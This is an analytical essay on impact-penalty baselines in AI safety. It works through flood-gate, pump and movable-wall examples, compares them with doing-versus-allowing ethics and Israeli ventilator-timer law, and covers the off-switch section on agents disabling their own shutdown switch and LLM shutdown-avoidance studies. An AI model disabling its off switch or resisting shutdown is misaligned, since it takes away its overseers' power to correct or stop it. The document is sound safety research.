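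## How do the baselines classify disabling a safeguard?

The gate above the river town is the simplest kind of safeguard. It opens only if the agent opens it, so both inaction baselines count the resulting flood against the agent. How much the flood counts depends on how soon the water arrives and whether the agent shuts the gate again. Nobody seems to have run an experiment with a flood gate, so the figures below come from applying the engineers' formulas to the town.

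### What opening the gate costs

Suppose the agent earns 4 for opening the gate, because a barge can then pass. The flood arrives three steps later and lasts. The weight β is 1 and the discount γ is 0.9. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent compares a future with the gate open to a future with the gate shut, and the penalty is

10 × 0.9³ = 7.29

Opening the gate would leave the agent with 4 − 7.29 = −3.29. Doing nothing leaves it with 0, so it keeps the gate shut. But if the water took ten steps to arrive, the penalty would be only 3.49, and the agent would open the gate.

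| Steps until the flood | Penalty | Reward minus penalty | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −6 | keeps the gate shut |
| 3 | 7.29 | −3.29 | keeps the gate shut |
| 8 | 4.30 | −0.30 | keeps the gate shut |
| 9 | 3.87 | 0.13 | opens the gate |
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.51 | opens the gate |

Designers can change how far off a flood must be before the agent opens the gate. Doubling β keeps the gate shut for floods up to 15 steps away, and raising γ to 0.99 keeps it shut for floods up to 91 steps away. But with any discount below 1, there is some delay beyond which the agent will open the gate for a barge and drown the town. None of the philosophers' accounts has such a cutoff, since removing a safety net is no more acceptable when the man has jumped from a higher floor and will take longer to land.

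Turner and colleagues use a different kind of rollout, which compares the two futures at a single later moment, the ninth time step in their experiments. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses anything that happens afterwards. If the designers looked only at the town's condition at that moment, a flood after three steps would receive the full penalty of 10 and a flood after ten steps would receive none.

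Without rollouts, the penalty nearly vanishes even when the flood is close. Right after the agent opens the gate, the town is as dry as it would be with the gate shut. An attainable utility measure looks ahead, but only to the best outcome the agent could achieve. The agent could still close the gate before the water arrives, so the town stays dry in that outcome, and the agent is penalized at most slightly for the time that closing would take. The agent then does nothing until it is too late to close the gate, and a stepwise baseline does not penalize this inaction. A rollout prevents this by assuming that the agent takes no further action, so the penalty reflects the flood that will come if nobody intervenes.

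The initial inaction baseline penalizes the flood even without rollouts, because the gate stays shut in a world where the agent has only taken no-ops. Once the water arrives, the agent receives a penalty of 10 at every step. If the agent runs indefinitely and discounts its future rewards at the same rate, these penalties total 10 × 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9), or 72.9, when discounted to the moment it opens the gate. It would then keep the gate shut even for a flood 30 steps away. However, an agent whose run ends two steps after it opens the gate receives no penalty, since the flood has not yet arrived. For this kind of reason, Vika recommends adding end-of-run rollouts to a modified version of this baseline.

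All these figures treat the town itself as the source of value. Relative reachability and attainable utility would register a flood only if it limited what the agent could do. In the comments on Vika's post, Alex Turner gave the example of vases breaking on the other side of the planet, which would never affect the agent's calculations. If the agent operates the gate from a distant control room, these measures might not register the town at all.

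### The same penalty as for a direct harm

Now suppose the agent leaves the gate alone and floods the town with water from its own reservoir, which also takes three steps to arrive. The stepwise penalty is again 7.29, and the penalty under the initial inaction baseline is again 10 for each flooded step. Neither formula depends on whether the agent set the water moving or only let it through.

Quinn, Bennett and McMahan would also class opening the gate as doing harm, though for different reasons. Foot (on the usual reading) and Rickless would say the agent merely allows the harm, at least if the river was already rising.

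The baselines give the same number whether the river is rising or has stood at one level for years, as long as the water would reach the town equally fast. A designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether still water is a threat, which is a difficulty for Rickless and for Barry and Øverland.

### Whether the verdict is defensible

Even a designer who agrees with Foot that the agent only allows the flood has good reason to penalize it for opening the gate, although an agent incurs no penalty for failing to build a gate for a town that never had one. Allowing harm still needs a justification and can be very wrong, as the case of Rachels's Jones shows, but an agent with no penalty would open the gate and let the town drown for a reward of 0.01. This designer's disagreement with someone who thinks the agent causes the flood is therefore about the size of the penalty.

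Barry and Øverland think enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it, so on their view the penalty for opening the gate on a coming flood should be somewhat smaller than the penalty for releasing the reservoir. But the compensation ratings that Barry and his colleagues collected give some support for equal penalties, because an agent whose model predicts the flood is in the same position as John when he knew that Tom would be hurt. The families also built on low ground because they expected the gate to stay shut, which is another reason not to discount the harm.

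This result is harder to defend when opening the gate would save more people than it endangers. Suppose the closed gate is diverting the river towards a larger town, which will flood in three steps unless the agent opens the gate. Flooding the larger town loses 30 per step, compared with 10 for the smaller one. Under the truncated rule, the penalty is still 7.29 for opening the gate and zero for leaving it shut, so an agent whose only reward is the 4 for the barge lets the larger town flood.

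The designers could also reward the agent for saving the larger town, by 30 × 0.9³, or 21.87. The agent would then open the gate under the truncated rule with β at 1. It would not open the gate under the absolute rule, which penalizes saving the larger town by 21.87 because that is also a change. The reward and penalty for the rescue cancel, leaving the 7.29 penalty for the smaller town, which outweighs the 4 for the barge. The agent would leave the gate closed however many people lived in the larger town.

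With the truncated rule and a reward for rescues, β can reproduce some of the verdicts of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. If β is 1, the agent will flood one town to save a slightly larger one, as a consequentialist would. If β is above 5, the agent will not kill one person to save five, which gives the usual verdict on Kamm's driver with the anti-venom. But many people who would forbid the driver to run over the man in the road would let the bystander turn the runaway trolley. Both cases involve one death that would not have happened by default, so no single value of β can give both verdicts.

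Opening the gate to save the larger town is more like turning the trolley, because the river will flood one of the towns anyway and the agent only changes which one. Refusing to open it therefore seems too strict. Refusing would be easier to defend if the agent wanted to flood the small town so that a rescue boat could cross it, because the small town would then be in the same position as the man in the road.

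An AI agent should arguably be stricter than a human bystander, because the engineers may have known about both towns when they closed the gate, and the agent's prediction may be wrong. These are reasons for the agent to tell the engineers and let them decide. But the penalty gives it no reason to ask, since it also incurs no penalty if it silently leaves the gate shut.

### Opening the gate for a moment

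If the agent opens the gate just long enough for the barge and closes it one step later, too little water gets through to do any damage. The stepwise penalty for opening the gate is still 7.29, because the rollout assumes that the agent will never act again. Since the reward for letting the barge through is only 4, the agent keeps the gate closed. Lindner and colleagues object to inaction rollouts on similar grounds, noting that an agent can jump but cannot plan its landing in the rollout.

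If the barge is worth 10, the agent opens the gate. One step later, the town will flood in two more steps unless the agent closes the gate. The truncated rule ignores the improvement from closing it, so the 7.29 penalty for opening it remains. The absolute rule counts the improvement as a change and adds a penalty of 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. The agent's total penalty would then be 15.39, even though it left the town exactly as it found it.

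The table gives the agent's total for a barge worth 10, discounted to the moment the agent opens the gate. An agent that kept the gate shut throughout would get 0.

| Baseline and difference rule | Opens the gate and leaves it open | Opens the gate and closes it one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, truncated | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute | 2.71 | −4.58 |
| Initial inaction without rollouts, either rule | −62.90 | 10 |

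Under the stepwise baseline with the absolute rule, the agent lets the town flood because closing the gate would incur a larger penalty. With the truncated rule it has no preference, so it would leave the gate open if closing it took any effort. Only the initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to close the gate.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case with the same structure. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, opening the door incurs a penalty for the vase whether or not the agent closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside with the door open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open incurs no further penalty. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with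 a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline for that reason.

They use the door to illustrate a delayed effect and don't discuss doing and allowing harm. But the door protects the vase from the wind just as the gate protects the town from the river. In Vika's version, the danger is that strangers will come in, which is closer to the philosophers' cases where one person removes a barrier and another does the damage.

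Someone who opened the gate would normally have a stronger duty to close it than a passer-by who found it open, as Hanna argues about the person who poisoned the teapot. The stepwise baseline treats the two people alike, and under the absolute rule it gives both a reason not to close the gate.

The stepwise baseline works better if the agent can set a timer to close the gate. If it does so before opening the gate, the rollout predicts that the gate will close and the town will stay dry. Opening the gate then incurs no penalty, and the agent gets its reward of 4 without endangering anyone. The baseline thus favours a safeguard that will come back on automatically over one that the agent merely plans to restore. This seems sensible, because the agent might break down while the gate is open.

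### Whether the agent changes its mind

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed the never-deployed baseline with Levinstein, commented on Vika's post that the stepwise penalty seemed time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if its preferences now conflict with those it will have later, which can give it a reason to restrict its own future choices. The gate seems to be an example. Before opening it, the agent faces a penalty of 7.29 for causing a flood, but one step later, under the absolute rule, it faces a penalty of 8.1 for preventing the same flood.

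A few days after that discussion began, Armstrong (2020) offered a narrower diagnosis in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* He considers two possible causes. Either the stepwise baseline causes the problem by resetting at every step, or measures such as attainable utility cause it by depending on the best the agent could do with its available actions. He concludes that the dependence on available actions is the cause. Without it, a stepwise penalty depends only on the previous and current states, which makes it an ordinary reward function. An agent that maximises an ordinary reward function has no interest in constraining itself.

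By this reasoning, the agent at the gate is consistent when value comes from the town's own condition, because a rollout of no-ops doesn't depend on what else the agent could do. The agent is penalized for the flood when it opens the gate, and preventing the flood afterward doesn't cancel the penalty. It therefore knows before opening the gate that it will have no reason to close it, and opens it anyway if the barge is worth enough.

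Attainable utility penalties can make an agent inconsistent. In Armstrong's example, a robot's penalty depends on how easily it could reach a button to the south. The penalty varies as the robot moves around during its task, and the robot can reduce it by blocking itself from going south for a while, even though it never wanted to go there. Similarly, an agent that works near the flood gate might lock itself out of the gate's control room so that its power over the gate stops varying. It then could not close the gate in an emergency.

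Armstrong adds that consistency in the technical sense may not help much. Designers can describe the same restriction either as removing an action or as moving to a state in which that action no longer works. An agent that has no reason to forbid itself an action may still have a reason to put itself in such a state.

### The agent's own off switch

Opening the gate has the same penalty under the truncated and absolute rules, because flooding the town is a loss. The two rules differ on disabling an off switch, which is a safeguard against the agent itself. An agent that disables its off switch gains options, because it can go on acting when it would otherwise have shut down.

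Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld (a simulated world made of squares) called Correction. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, but the episode ends before it can get there unless it disables the off switch within two steps. A hidden performance score deducts 2 for disabling the switch. An agent that disables it and reaches the goal therefore scores −1, while an agent that accepts shutdown scores 0, the best possible result.

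Krakovna and colleagues borrowed this world from Turner and colleagues and ran it with the initial inaction baseline and no rollouts. The other results in the table below are from Turner and colleagues.

| Baseline | Difference rule | Rollouts | Does the agent disable the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | truncated | with or without | yes |
| Initial inaction | absolute | with or without | no |
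| Stepwise inaction | truncated | with | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | absolute | with | no |
| Stepwise inaction | absolute | without | yes |

With the initial inaction baseline, the agent in the comparison world shuts down after two steps. It can then reach no other states and collect no more reward, so its value V(s′) is close to zero by any of these measures. The agent that has disabled the switch still has its options, so V(s) is large. The difference V(s′) − V(s) is therefore negative, and the truncated rule turns it into 0 while the absolute rule turns it into a large penalty. This held for both relative reachability and attainable utility in Krakovna and colleagues' runs. Agents with their simpler unreachability measure also avoided disabling the switch, presumably because an agent without an off switch cannot reach the state in which it is shut down.

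Krakovna and colleagues mention that their result did not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

The last row of the table shows the same weakness as opening the gate without rollouts. Turner and colleagues explain it with a single auxiliary reward function that gives the agent 1 for every step it remains on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, it can collect 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount of 0.996. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, and they put the attainable total at γ/(1 − γ), or 249. The penalty is the difference, only 1. If the baseline is instead a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing, the agent is shut down and the penalty is 250.

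Their full method divides the penalty by the total that the agent could attain after doing nothing, then multiplies it by a weight, 0.67 by default. In this example, the agent without rollouts would receive a penalty of about 0.003 for disabling the switch and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Raising the weight above 1 made such agents leave the switch alone. But at that weight, the penalty for ending the episode at the goal exceeds the reward for reaching it, so the agent has no reason to finish its task even in a world without a switch.

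The initial inaction baseline does not need rollouts here because the agent in the comparison world stays off. An agent that has disabled its switch differs from that inactive agent at every later step, and the absolute rule penalizes the difference each time. After the first few steps, the stepwise baseline compares the agent with one that has also lost its switch, so the penalty stops.

Designers who use the stepwise baseline must therefore choose between the truncated rule, which lets the agent disable its off switch, and the absolute rule, which protects the switch but also penalises the agent 8.1 for closing the gate. The absolute rule also gives the agent no reason to repair a switch it has already disabled. Without the switch, the agent will keep running by default, and restoring it would lead to shutdown and the loss of nearly all the agent's options, which both rules penalise. In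 the comments on Vika's post, Turner raised a similar worry about a baseline that compares each outcome with the current state. An agent that is running and able to avoid shutdown would incur a large penalty for letting itself shut down.

The truncated rule fails here partly because reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can do, while the switch protects people from what the agent might do. If the people's ability to stop the agent were one of the sources of value, the truncated rule would count disabling the switch as a loss.

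*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends attainable utility preservation to a game in which an assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a human's decision, or shut itself down. The paper defines the switch as working in a given state only if the assistant would end up off after waiting and being told to turn off. A designer can apply this test to the switch directly, without relying on the size of the assistant's set of options. But the designer has to know in advance that the switch matters, and the test would not protect a flood gate that the designer hadn't listed.

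The inaction baselines remain in use, but no one seems to have retested the impact penalties in the off-switch world in 2025 or 2026. Tong and colleagues' 2025 penalty, which counts only losses, would presumably fail to protect an off switch if applied to an agent's own options, as Turner and colleagues' truncated version did.

Newer shutdown experiments mostly use language models and examine what they choose or say, rather than the effect of an impact penalty. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 report by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. It also cites two groups that in 2026 studied models' decisions about replacing software and their attempts to preserve other models. The steering paper's own experiment has a small model choose between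 KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and the paper cautions that choosing KEEP does not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. An impact penalty doesn't depend on motive, so an agent that disables its switch by accident while pursuing its goal receives the same penalty as one that does it to stay on.

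## How do the baselines classify stopping a protective service?

The flood gate stays shut when the agent does nothing, so ending its protection takes an act. But engineers can build a pump to run until someone turns it off or to run only while someone works it. The stepwise inaction baseline treats an agent that stops pumping very differently under these two designs, even if the river, the town and the flood are the same.

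### One pump with two kinds of control

Suppose the river is high and only the pump keeps the town dry. The pump is manual, so it moves water only in steps when the agent operates it. Just after a step of pumping, the town would stay dry for three more steps without further pumping. If the agent then does nothing for a step, the town has two dry steps left.

Stopping is then a no-op, so the actual and baseline states are identical, and so are their rollouts. The penalty is therefore 0, no matter how many people live in the town.

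Under the absolute rule, it is the agent that carries on pumping that incurs a penalty. The flood comes after three steps in the rollout from the actual state and after two steps in the rollout from the baseline, so each step of pumping costs

10 × (0.9² − 0.9³) = 0.81

The truncated rule gives a penalty of 0 for running the pump, because postponing a flood is a gain. Under the absolute rule, with β at 1, the agent avoids a penalty of 0.81 in every step it leaves the pump alone. It will keep the town dry only if its reward for each step of pumping is more than 0.81.

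Now suppose the pump runs automatically until the agent sends a stop command, which takes effect at the end of the step. Doing nothing leaves the pump running, so keeping the town dry incurs no penalty. After a stop command, the town has three dry steps left, while in the baseline it never floods. The penalty under either rule is 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, the same as for opening the gate on a flood three steps away.

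| Control | Difference rule | Penalty for keeping the town dry | Penalty for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Manual | absolute | 0.81 per step | 0 |
| Automatic | either | 0 | 7.29 |

Engineers could also fit a timer that runs the pump for ten steps and then stops it unless the agent renews it. Letting the timer run out is a no-op and incurs no penalty. Renewing it at the last moment postpones the flood from two steps away to twelve, which incurs a penalty of 10 × (0.9² − 0.9¹²), or 5.28, under the absolute rule.

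If the agent keeps the town dry for ever and discounts its rewards at the same rate, the renewals incur a total penalty of 8.1. The total is the same if the agent works the manual pump for ever or converts it into an automatic one in a single step. The absolute rule therefore gives the same penalty for saving the town however the agent divides up the work. The penalty for stopping depends on whether the pump is manual or automatic. An agent that has automated the pump incurs a penalty of 7.29 for ending a service that it could have ended without penalty the day before.

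Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent that began the service itself can stop either pump without penalty. Under the absolute rule without rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty of 10 for each step in which the town is dry and would otherwise have flooded, which gives it a much stronger reason to stop than the stepwise baseline does. But if the automatic pump was already running when the agent started work, it keeps running in the baseline too, so an agent that turns it off incurs a penalty of 10 for every flooded step.

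### Whether the control could matter morally

Persson and Savulescu's account is closest to the stepwise baseline, because they ask what would have happened if the agent had made no decision. By that test, an agent lets the town flood if it stops working a manual pump, but causes the flood if it turns off an automatic one. They give this difference no moral weight of its own, so their account does not justify the gap between 0 and 7.29.

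Quinn would classify the two pumps as the stepwise baseline does, and he would also think the difference between them matters. His view is the strongest support for that baseline. But his case of the man on the train suggests that an agent that abandons the manual pump because it wants water in the streets may be doing harm.

The other accounts give reasons not to follow the control. The man in Impoverished Village has to act to stop the payment, yet most people think he merely allows harm. Kamm thinks it makes no difference whether the agent has to press a button to stop. McMahan would presumably treat the automatic pump as he treats the respirator, because the pump burns somebody's fuel.

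Whether the pump is automatic or manual also doesn't show how much people rely on it, since families who know that an operator has run it by hand every night for ten years may rely on it as much as they would on an automatic one.

### Ventilators with timers

Israeli lawmakers had to decide almost the same question about ventilators, which keep patients breathing. Ravitsky (2005) explains in *Timers on ventilators* that Jewish religious law, the Halakha, generally lets doctors withhold treatment from a dying patient but traditionally doesn't let them withdraw treatment they have started. Halakhic writers compare the dying person to a flickering candle that nobody may touch. On this view, a patient may refuse a ventilator but may not ask to come off one.

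In 2000, Israel's health minister set up a public committee on the dying patient, and Ravitsky served on it. The committee distinguished between discrete and continuous treatment instead of between withholding and withdrawing it. Dialysis is discrete because it comes in separate sessions, so a doctor who stops it only declines to begin the next session. Ventilation is continuous, so a doctor who stops it is withdrawing treatment. The committee proposed making ventilation discrete by attaching timers to ventilators. Each would run for a set period, such as a week, and turn itself off unless someone extended the period.

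The Knesset, Israel's parliament, adopted this approach in *The Dying Patient Law, 2005*. Section 21 does not permit doctors to withdraw continuous treatment from a terminally ill patient if this could cause death, even when the patient is competent, but it lets them refrain from renewing cyclical treatment. Under Section 3, a treatment that is continuous by nature counts as cyclical if someone has planned in advance, using suitable technology, to give it in cycles.

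An ordinary ventilator is like the automatic pump, and a ventilator on a timer is like the pump that the agent has to renew. The law and the stepwise baseline therefore both treat switching off a machine as an act and not renewing it as an omission. Under both, engineers can turn a serious act into a permitted omission by putting the machine on a timer.

Ravitsky discusses the objection that a timer is a "displacement of ethics by trickery". She replies that the religious objection is to the procedure, not the outcome. A court may refuse to convict on tainted evidence even when the defendant deserves conviction. By the same reasoning, people who find a permissible way to reach a justified outcome are not cheating.

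This reply depends on the outcome being justified. In Ravitsky's cases it is, because the patient is dying and wants the treatment to end. The law's permission not to renew treatment is likewise subject to rules about patients who do not want their lives prolonged, and another section directs doctors to respect the wishes of patients who do. A doctor who let the timer run out on a patient who wanted to live could not use the timer as an excuse. The people of the river town have not asked the agent to stop pumping, so the Israeli timers do not support a zero penalty in that case.

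In *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, Barilan (2015) questions the distinction. He points out that some early ventilation relied on assistants who pumped air into patients' lungs by hand, as people still do in disasters when there is no machine or electricity. Each squeeze of the bag is a deliberate act, so manual ventilation is in principle discrete, a series of separate acts, and an assistant who stops merely omits the next one. On Barilan's view, the idea of actively disconnecting a patient is a by-product of automation. Hospitals also use portable ventilators that need a new oxygen tank from time to time. These are discrete in practice, but the committee that drafted the law did not discuss them.

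According to Barilan, doctors first used ventilators for patients with polio or under anaesthesia, who could expect years of life if the machine didn't fail. Engineers therefore made it very hard for an ordinary ventilator to stop by accident. A timer takes away some of that safety, since the machine stops whenever people fail to renew it. Barilan thinks this conflict between safety and choice has no complete solution.

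He also argues that forbidding disconnection can shorten lives. In his example, Roger, who is sixty and has a degenerative disease, would like to try a ventilator but may refuse it for fear that he could never come off it. The truncated rule creates a similar problem for the agent at the river. It gives no credit for starting an automatic pump but adds a penalty of 7.29 for turning it off. An agent that could run the pump for only a week, while families moved their belongings to higher ground, might do better never to start. With a manual pump, the agent could help for a week and leave without penalty.

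### How the Israeli rule has fared

The timers have had little effect. Eight years after the law passed, *Timer to turn off patient ventilators in hospitals being tested* (Siegel-Itzkovich) reported that the health ministry was paying 50,000 shekels for each of ten devices, which would run for 24 hours and give a warning after 12. Charles Sprung, the doctor who had volunteered to test them, said that technical problems had plagued the timers and that he could not predict when they would be ready. In 2015, Barilan wrote that a Jerusalem hospital's review board had just approved a pilot study. No later report of hospitals using them has turned up.

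Courts have found another way round the rule. In a 2014 case that *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) describes, a patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the body, asked to come off a ventilator. The attorney general suggested lowering the ventilator's oxygen step by step to 21%, the level in ordinary air and too little to keep the patient alive. The court agreed. According to the Library of Congress (2015), the Movement for a Jewish State complained that the ruling harmed the breakthrough on state and religion that had led to the law.

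Another ALS patient, Michael Podolsky, died on 25 September 2025 after a Tel Aviv court allowed doctors to reduce his life support, as the blog post *My life now is hell and I want to end it* (2025) records. The judge ruled that reducing treatment to a minimum and adding nothing further was not active disconnection, and so kept to "the principle of passivity", according to Ynetnews' *ALS patient undergoes court-approved euthanasia at Sheba hospital*.

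This reasoning would fail under the stepwise baseline. If the agent turned the automatic pump down until it moved too little water to protect the town, the rollout would show the same flood as if the agent had turned the pump off, and the penalty would be the same. The agent avoids the penalty only when the flood would also follow from doing nothing, no matter how it describes its act or how gradually it carries it out.

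The law covers only patients whom doctors expect to die within six months, so many patients fall outside it. Globes' *What to Do to Avoid Prolonging a Life of Suffering*, a Hebrew legal column, reports that a court allowed a woman with ALS to come off her ventilator completely, and that the state did not object. Israeli courts had also allowed this before the law. Itay Arad, for example, won his request in 1996 and came off the ventilator two years later.

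Doctors do not always follow the line either. Gilbar and Karako Eyal (2018) interviewed Israeli physicians and found differences between their practice and the legal limits on withdrawing ventilation. But the line still has defenders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a commission that included Israel's National Bioethics Council advised hospitals on scarce equipment. Its *Israeli Position Paper* recommended considering an end to intermittent treatments such as dialysis for ventilated patients with poor chances. The members split about equally on disconnecting the ventilators.

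*End-of-Life Care in Israel* (2012) argues that the law moved the country from an approach based on patients' rights to one based on physicians' duties. This may explain why the control on the machine matters so much under the law. What the doctor physically did is relevant to whether they kept a duty not to intervene, but much less relevant to someone concerned with what happens to the patient. Designers who use an impact penalty are closer to this second position, because the penalty is supposed to limit what happens to the world.

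### Taking over from a human operator

The stepwise baseline also misses the flood when the agent stops working the manual pump that it took over from the woman. The table compares the penalties for continuing to pump and for stopping, assuming that nobody would have stepped in if the agent had been idle.

| Baseline | Difference rule | Agent keeps pumping | Agent stops and the town floods |
|---|---|---|---|
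| Stepwise, with rollouts | truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | absolute | 0.81 per step | 0 |
| Initial inaction, without rollouts | truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Initial inaction, without rollouts | absolute | 10 per step | 0 |
| Never-deployed, without rollouts | either | 0 | 10 per flooded step |

The never-deployed baseline counts the flood. It is also the only baseline that never penalises good work, even under the absolute rule, because without the AI the woman would also have kept the town dry. This holds whether the pump is manual or automatic, since the town stays dry in the comparison either way.

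This result lasts only as long as someone would have done the job without the agent. Suppose the woman would have retired after five years and the company would have found nobody to replace her. From then on, the town floods in the never-deployed world, so an agent that stops in the sixth year incurs no penalty. If the company would have hired a successor, the penalty continues. Whether an agent with a long record of service is penalized for stopping therefore depends on a guess about whom the company would have employed. The guess is easy in the first weeks after a handover, which is when a designer would have most use for it.

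Lindner and colleagues describe a more dangerous inherited service, in which an agent takes over the controls of a moving car from a human. In the initial inaction baseline, the car is already moving and nobody is driving, so it may crash. If nobody had deployed the agent, the human would have kept driving. An agent that takes the controls and then does nothing has therefore caused the crash by the never-deployed standard, but its behavior matches both no-op baselines exactly.

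### When doing nothing means a crash

Engineers knew about this weakness from driving examples before anyone applied it to philosophical cases. In the red light example, Vika showed that the stepwise baseline gives a car no reason to brake for a pedestrian once it has accelerated. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any task that needs continuous control. An agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing, so a baseline meant to represent safe behaviour would include that crash.

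Steering is like working the manual pump. If each correction delays a crash from two steps away to three, and the crash is as bad as the flood, the absolute rule adds 0.81 to the agent's penalty for every correction and nothing for letting go of the wheel.

Armstrong suggested in the comments on Vika's post that the pedestrian example shows the need for what he called semantic structure, meaning that the measure should treat a pedestrian's death as bad and a pigeon's flight from the road as harmless. Vika answered that the deviation measure should penalise the death more, but that the example was about the agent having no reason to undo a delayed effect, whatever the effect is. Placing a higher value on the pedestrian's life would make the agent less willing to set off but no more willing to brake, and under the absolute rule it would increase the penalty for braking.

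The car is a worse case for the baselines than the pump. Several philosophers would agree that an operator who leaves a manual pump only allows the flood, because the danger comes from the river. But a moving car is itself the danger, and nearly everyone would say that a driver who takes his hands off the wheel at speed and kills someone has done harm. Even Quinn would probably agree, since a driver who lets his car run on towards his destination is in much the same position as the man on the train. The stepwise baseline gives both the pump operator and the driver a penalty of 0, though at most one of them deserves it.

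### Why designers might keep the no-op free

Designers could fix the manual pump case by penalizing the agent for the flood whenever it stops pumping. The best argument against this is that it would give the agent a reason to stop its operators from turning it off. An agent that has been turned off is in effect taking one no-op after another, and the stepwise baseline adds no penalty for these. If ending the service carried a penalty of 8.1, the agent would receive the same penalty when its operators turned it off.

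A fix suggested in the comments on Vika's post would produce this result. A reader, adamShimi, proposed comparing both braking and driving on with the current state of the world, because killing someone is surely a bigger change than braking. In the pump example, the town is dry now, so without rollouts the agent would incur a penalty of 10 when the water arrived and none for keeping the town dry.

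Turner said this baseline would heavily penalise an agent for letting itself be turned off, although he also said he liked the baseline a lot. With the auxiliary function from his off-switch example, which rewards the agent for every step it stays on, the penalty for accepting shutdown would be 250 before any scaling. When shutdown happens by default, the stepwise baseline with rollouts does not penalise the agent for accepting it.

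This is a serious argument for giving the no-op no penalty, but it doesn't fully support the stepwise baseline, because it doesn't justify the 0.81 penalty for pumping. Only gains in the agent's own options threaten the off switch, so designers could keep the absolute rule for those options and apply the truncated rule to the town's condition. Pumping would then incur no penalty unless it also increased the agent's options, and the off switch would be as safe as before.

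In the same discussion, Turner said impact measures have two purposes, preventing catastrophic power-seeking and limiting unwanted side effects. He thinks the second is hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent. His reply to adamShimi concerns the first purpose. But the flood is a side effect, and the designer of a modest agent that only works a pump may reasonably worry more about the flood than about the agent holding on to power.

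An unpenalized no-op also doesn't make an agent indifferent to shutdown, because the agent may lose future reward. To keep it at the manual pump under the absolute rule, the company might give it a reward of 1 for every dry step. After the penalty, it would have 0.19 left per step, or 1.9 in total at a discount of 0.9, which it would lose if the operators turned it off. Lindner and colleagues raise this problem against Krakovna's proposal to reward an agent in every state where its task remains complete. A higher reward strengthens the agent's reasons both to keep pumping and to avoid shutdown.

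The defence also conflates two events. Operators who turn off the agent have decided that the pumping should end, or at least have taken that risk. An agent that leaves the pump to earn a reward elsewhere has made the decision itself. To avoid penalising shutdown, designers need a zero penalty only when the operators decide. But the baseline compares only states, and the town's state is the same in both cases, so the baseline cannot give the two events different penalties unless the designers add a record of who decided.

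Designers can solve the pump problem more simply by fitting the automatic control. Operators can then turn off the agent without flooding the town or penalizing the agent, while an agent that turns off the pump incurs a penalty of 7.29. This is the reverse of what the Israeli committee did with ventilators, because it turns stopping the pump from an omission into an act. It also makes shutdown safe, which removing the penalty for the no-op does not do alone, since a town with a manual pump floods when its agent is turned off, whether or not the agent is penalized.

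A car on a highway would need something similar, such as a way to stop safely whenever the agent gives no command. Lindner and colleagues note that experts can sometimes design a safe default policy by hand, but that this takes time and is not always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks.

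## How do the baselines classify taking back resources?

The movable wall in the river example stays up on its own, but it can protect only one place at a time. An agent that put it up for one group may later find a second group who need it more, much as a doctor with one respirator may find that five new patients need it.

### One wall and two sites

Suppose the river threatens two sites. A flood would cause a loss of 10 at site A and a loss of 50 at site B. The agent put its only wall up at A, and it moves the wall to B before the water arrives. The figures below ignore discounting and compare only the final states of the two sites, although the initial inaction baseline applies its penalty again at every step while the difference lasts.

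Each site is a separate source of value with a weight of 1. The stepwise baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent leaves the wall where it is. In that world, A stays dry and B floods. In the actual world, A floods and B stays dry, so A is worse off by 10 and B is better off by 50. The truncated rule gives a penalty of 10, with no credit for B's gain. The absolute rule gives a penalty of 10 + 50 = 60.

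The initial inaction baseline compares each outcome with a world in which the agent never put up a wall, so both sites flood. Moving the wall leaves A no worse off than in that world, so the truncated rule gives a penalty of 0. The absolute rule gives a penalty of 50 for moving the wall and 10 for leaving it at A, because in each case the site that stays dry would otherwise have flooded.

The table adds a second version, in which A's residents had built the wall themselves before the agent started work. It also shows the penalty for removing the wall and protecting neither site.

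| Who put the wall up at A | Baseline | Difference rule | Leave it at A | Move it to B | Take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Stepwise | truncated | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The agent | Stepwise | absolute | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| The agent | Initial inaction | truncated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent | Initial inaction | absolute | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| The residents | Stepwise | truncated | 0 | 10 | 10 |
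| The residents | Stepwise | absolute | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| The residents | Initial inaction | truncated | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The residents | Initial inaction | absolute | 0 | 60 | 10 |

The absolute rule gives poor results under both baselines. Suppose the designers offer a reward of 50 for saving B and set β to 1. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent would end up with −10 for moving the wall, so it leaves the wall at A and lets B flood, even though B is worth five times as much. Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty for the agent's own wall grows with the value of what the wall saves. The agent would end up with −10 for leaving the wall at A, and with 0 for either moving it to B or taking it away and letting both sites flood, so it has no reason to prefer saving B to saving neither site.

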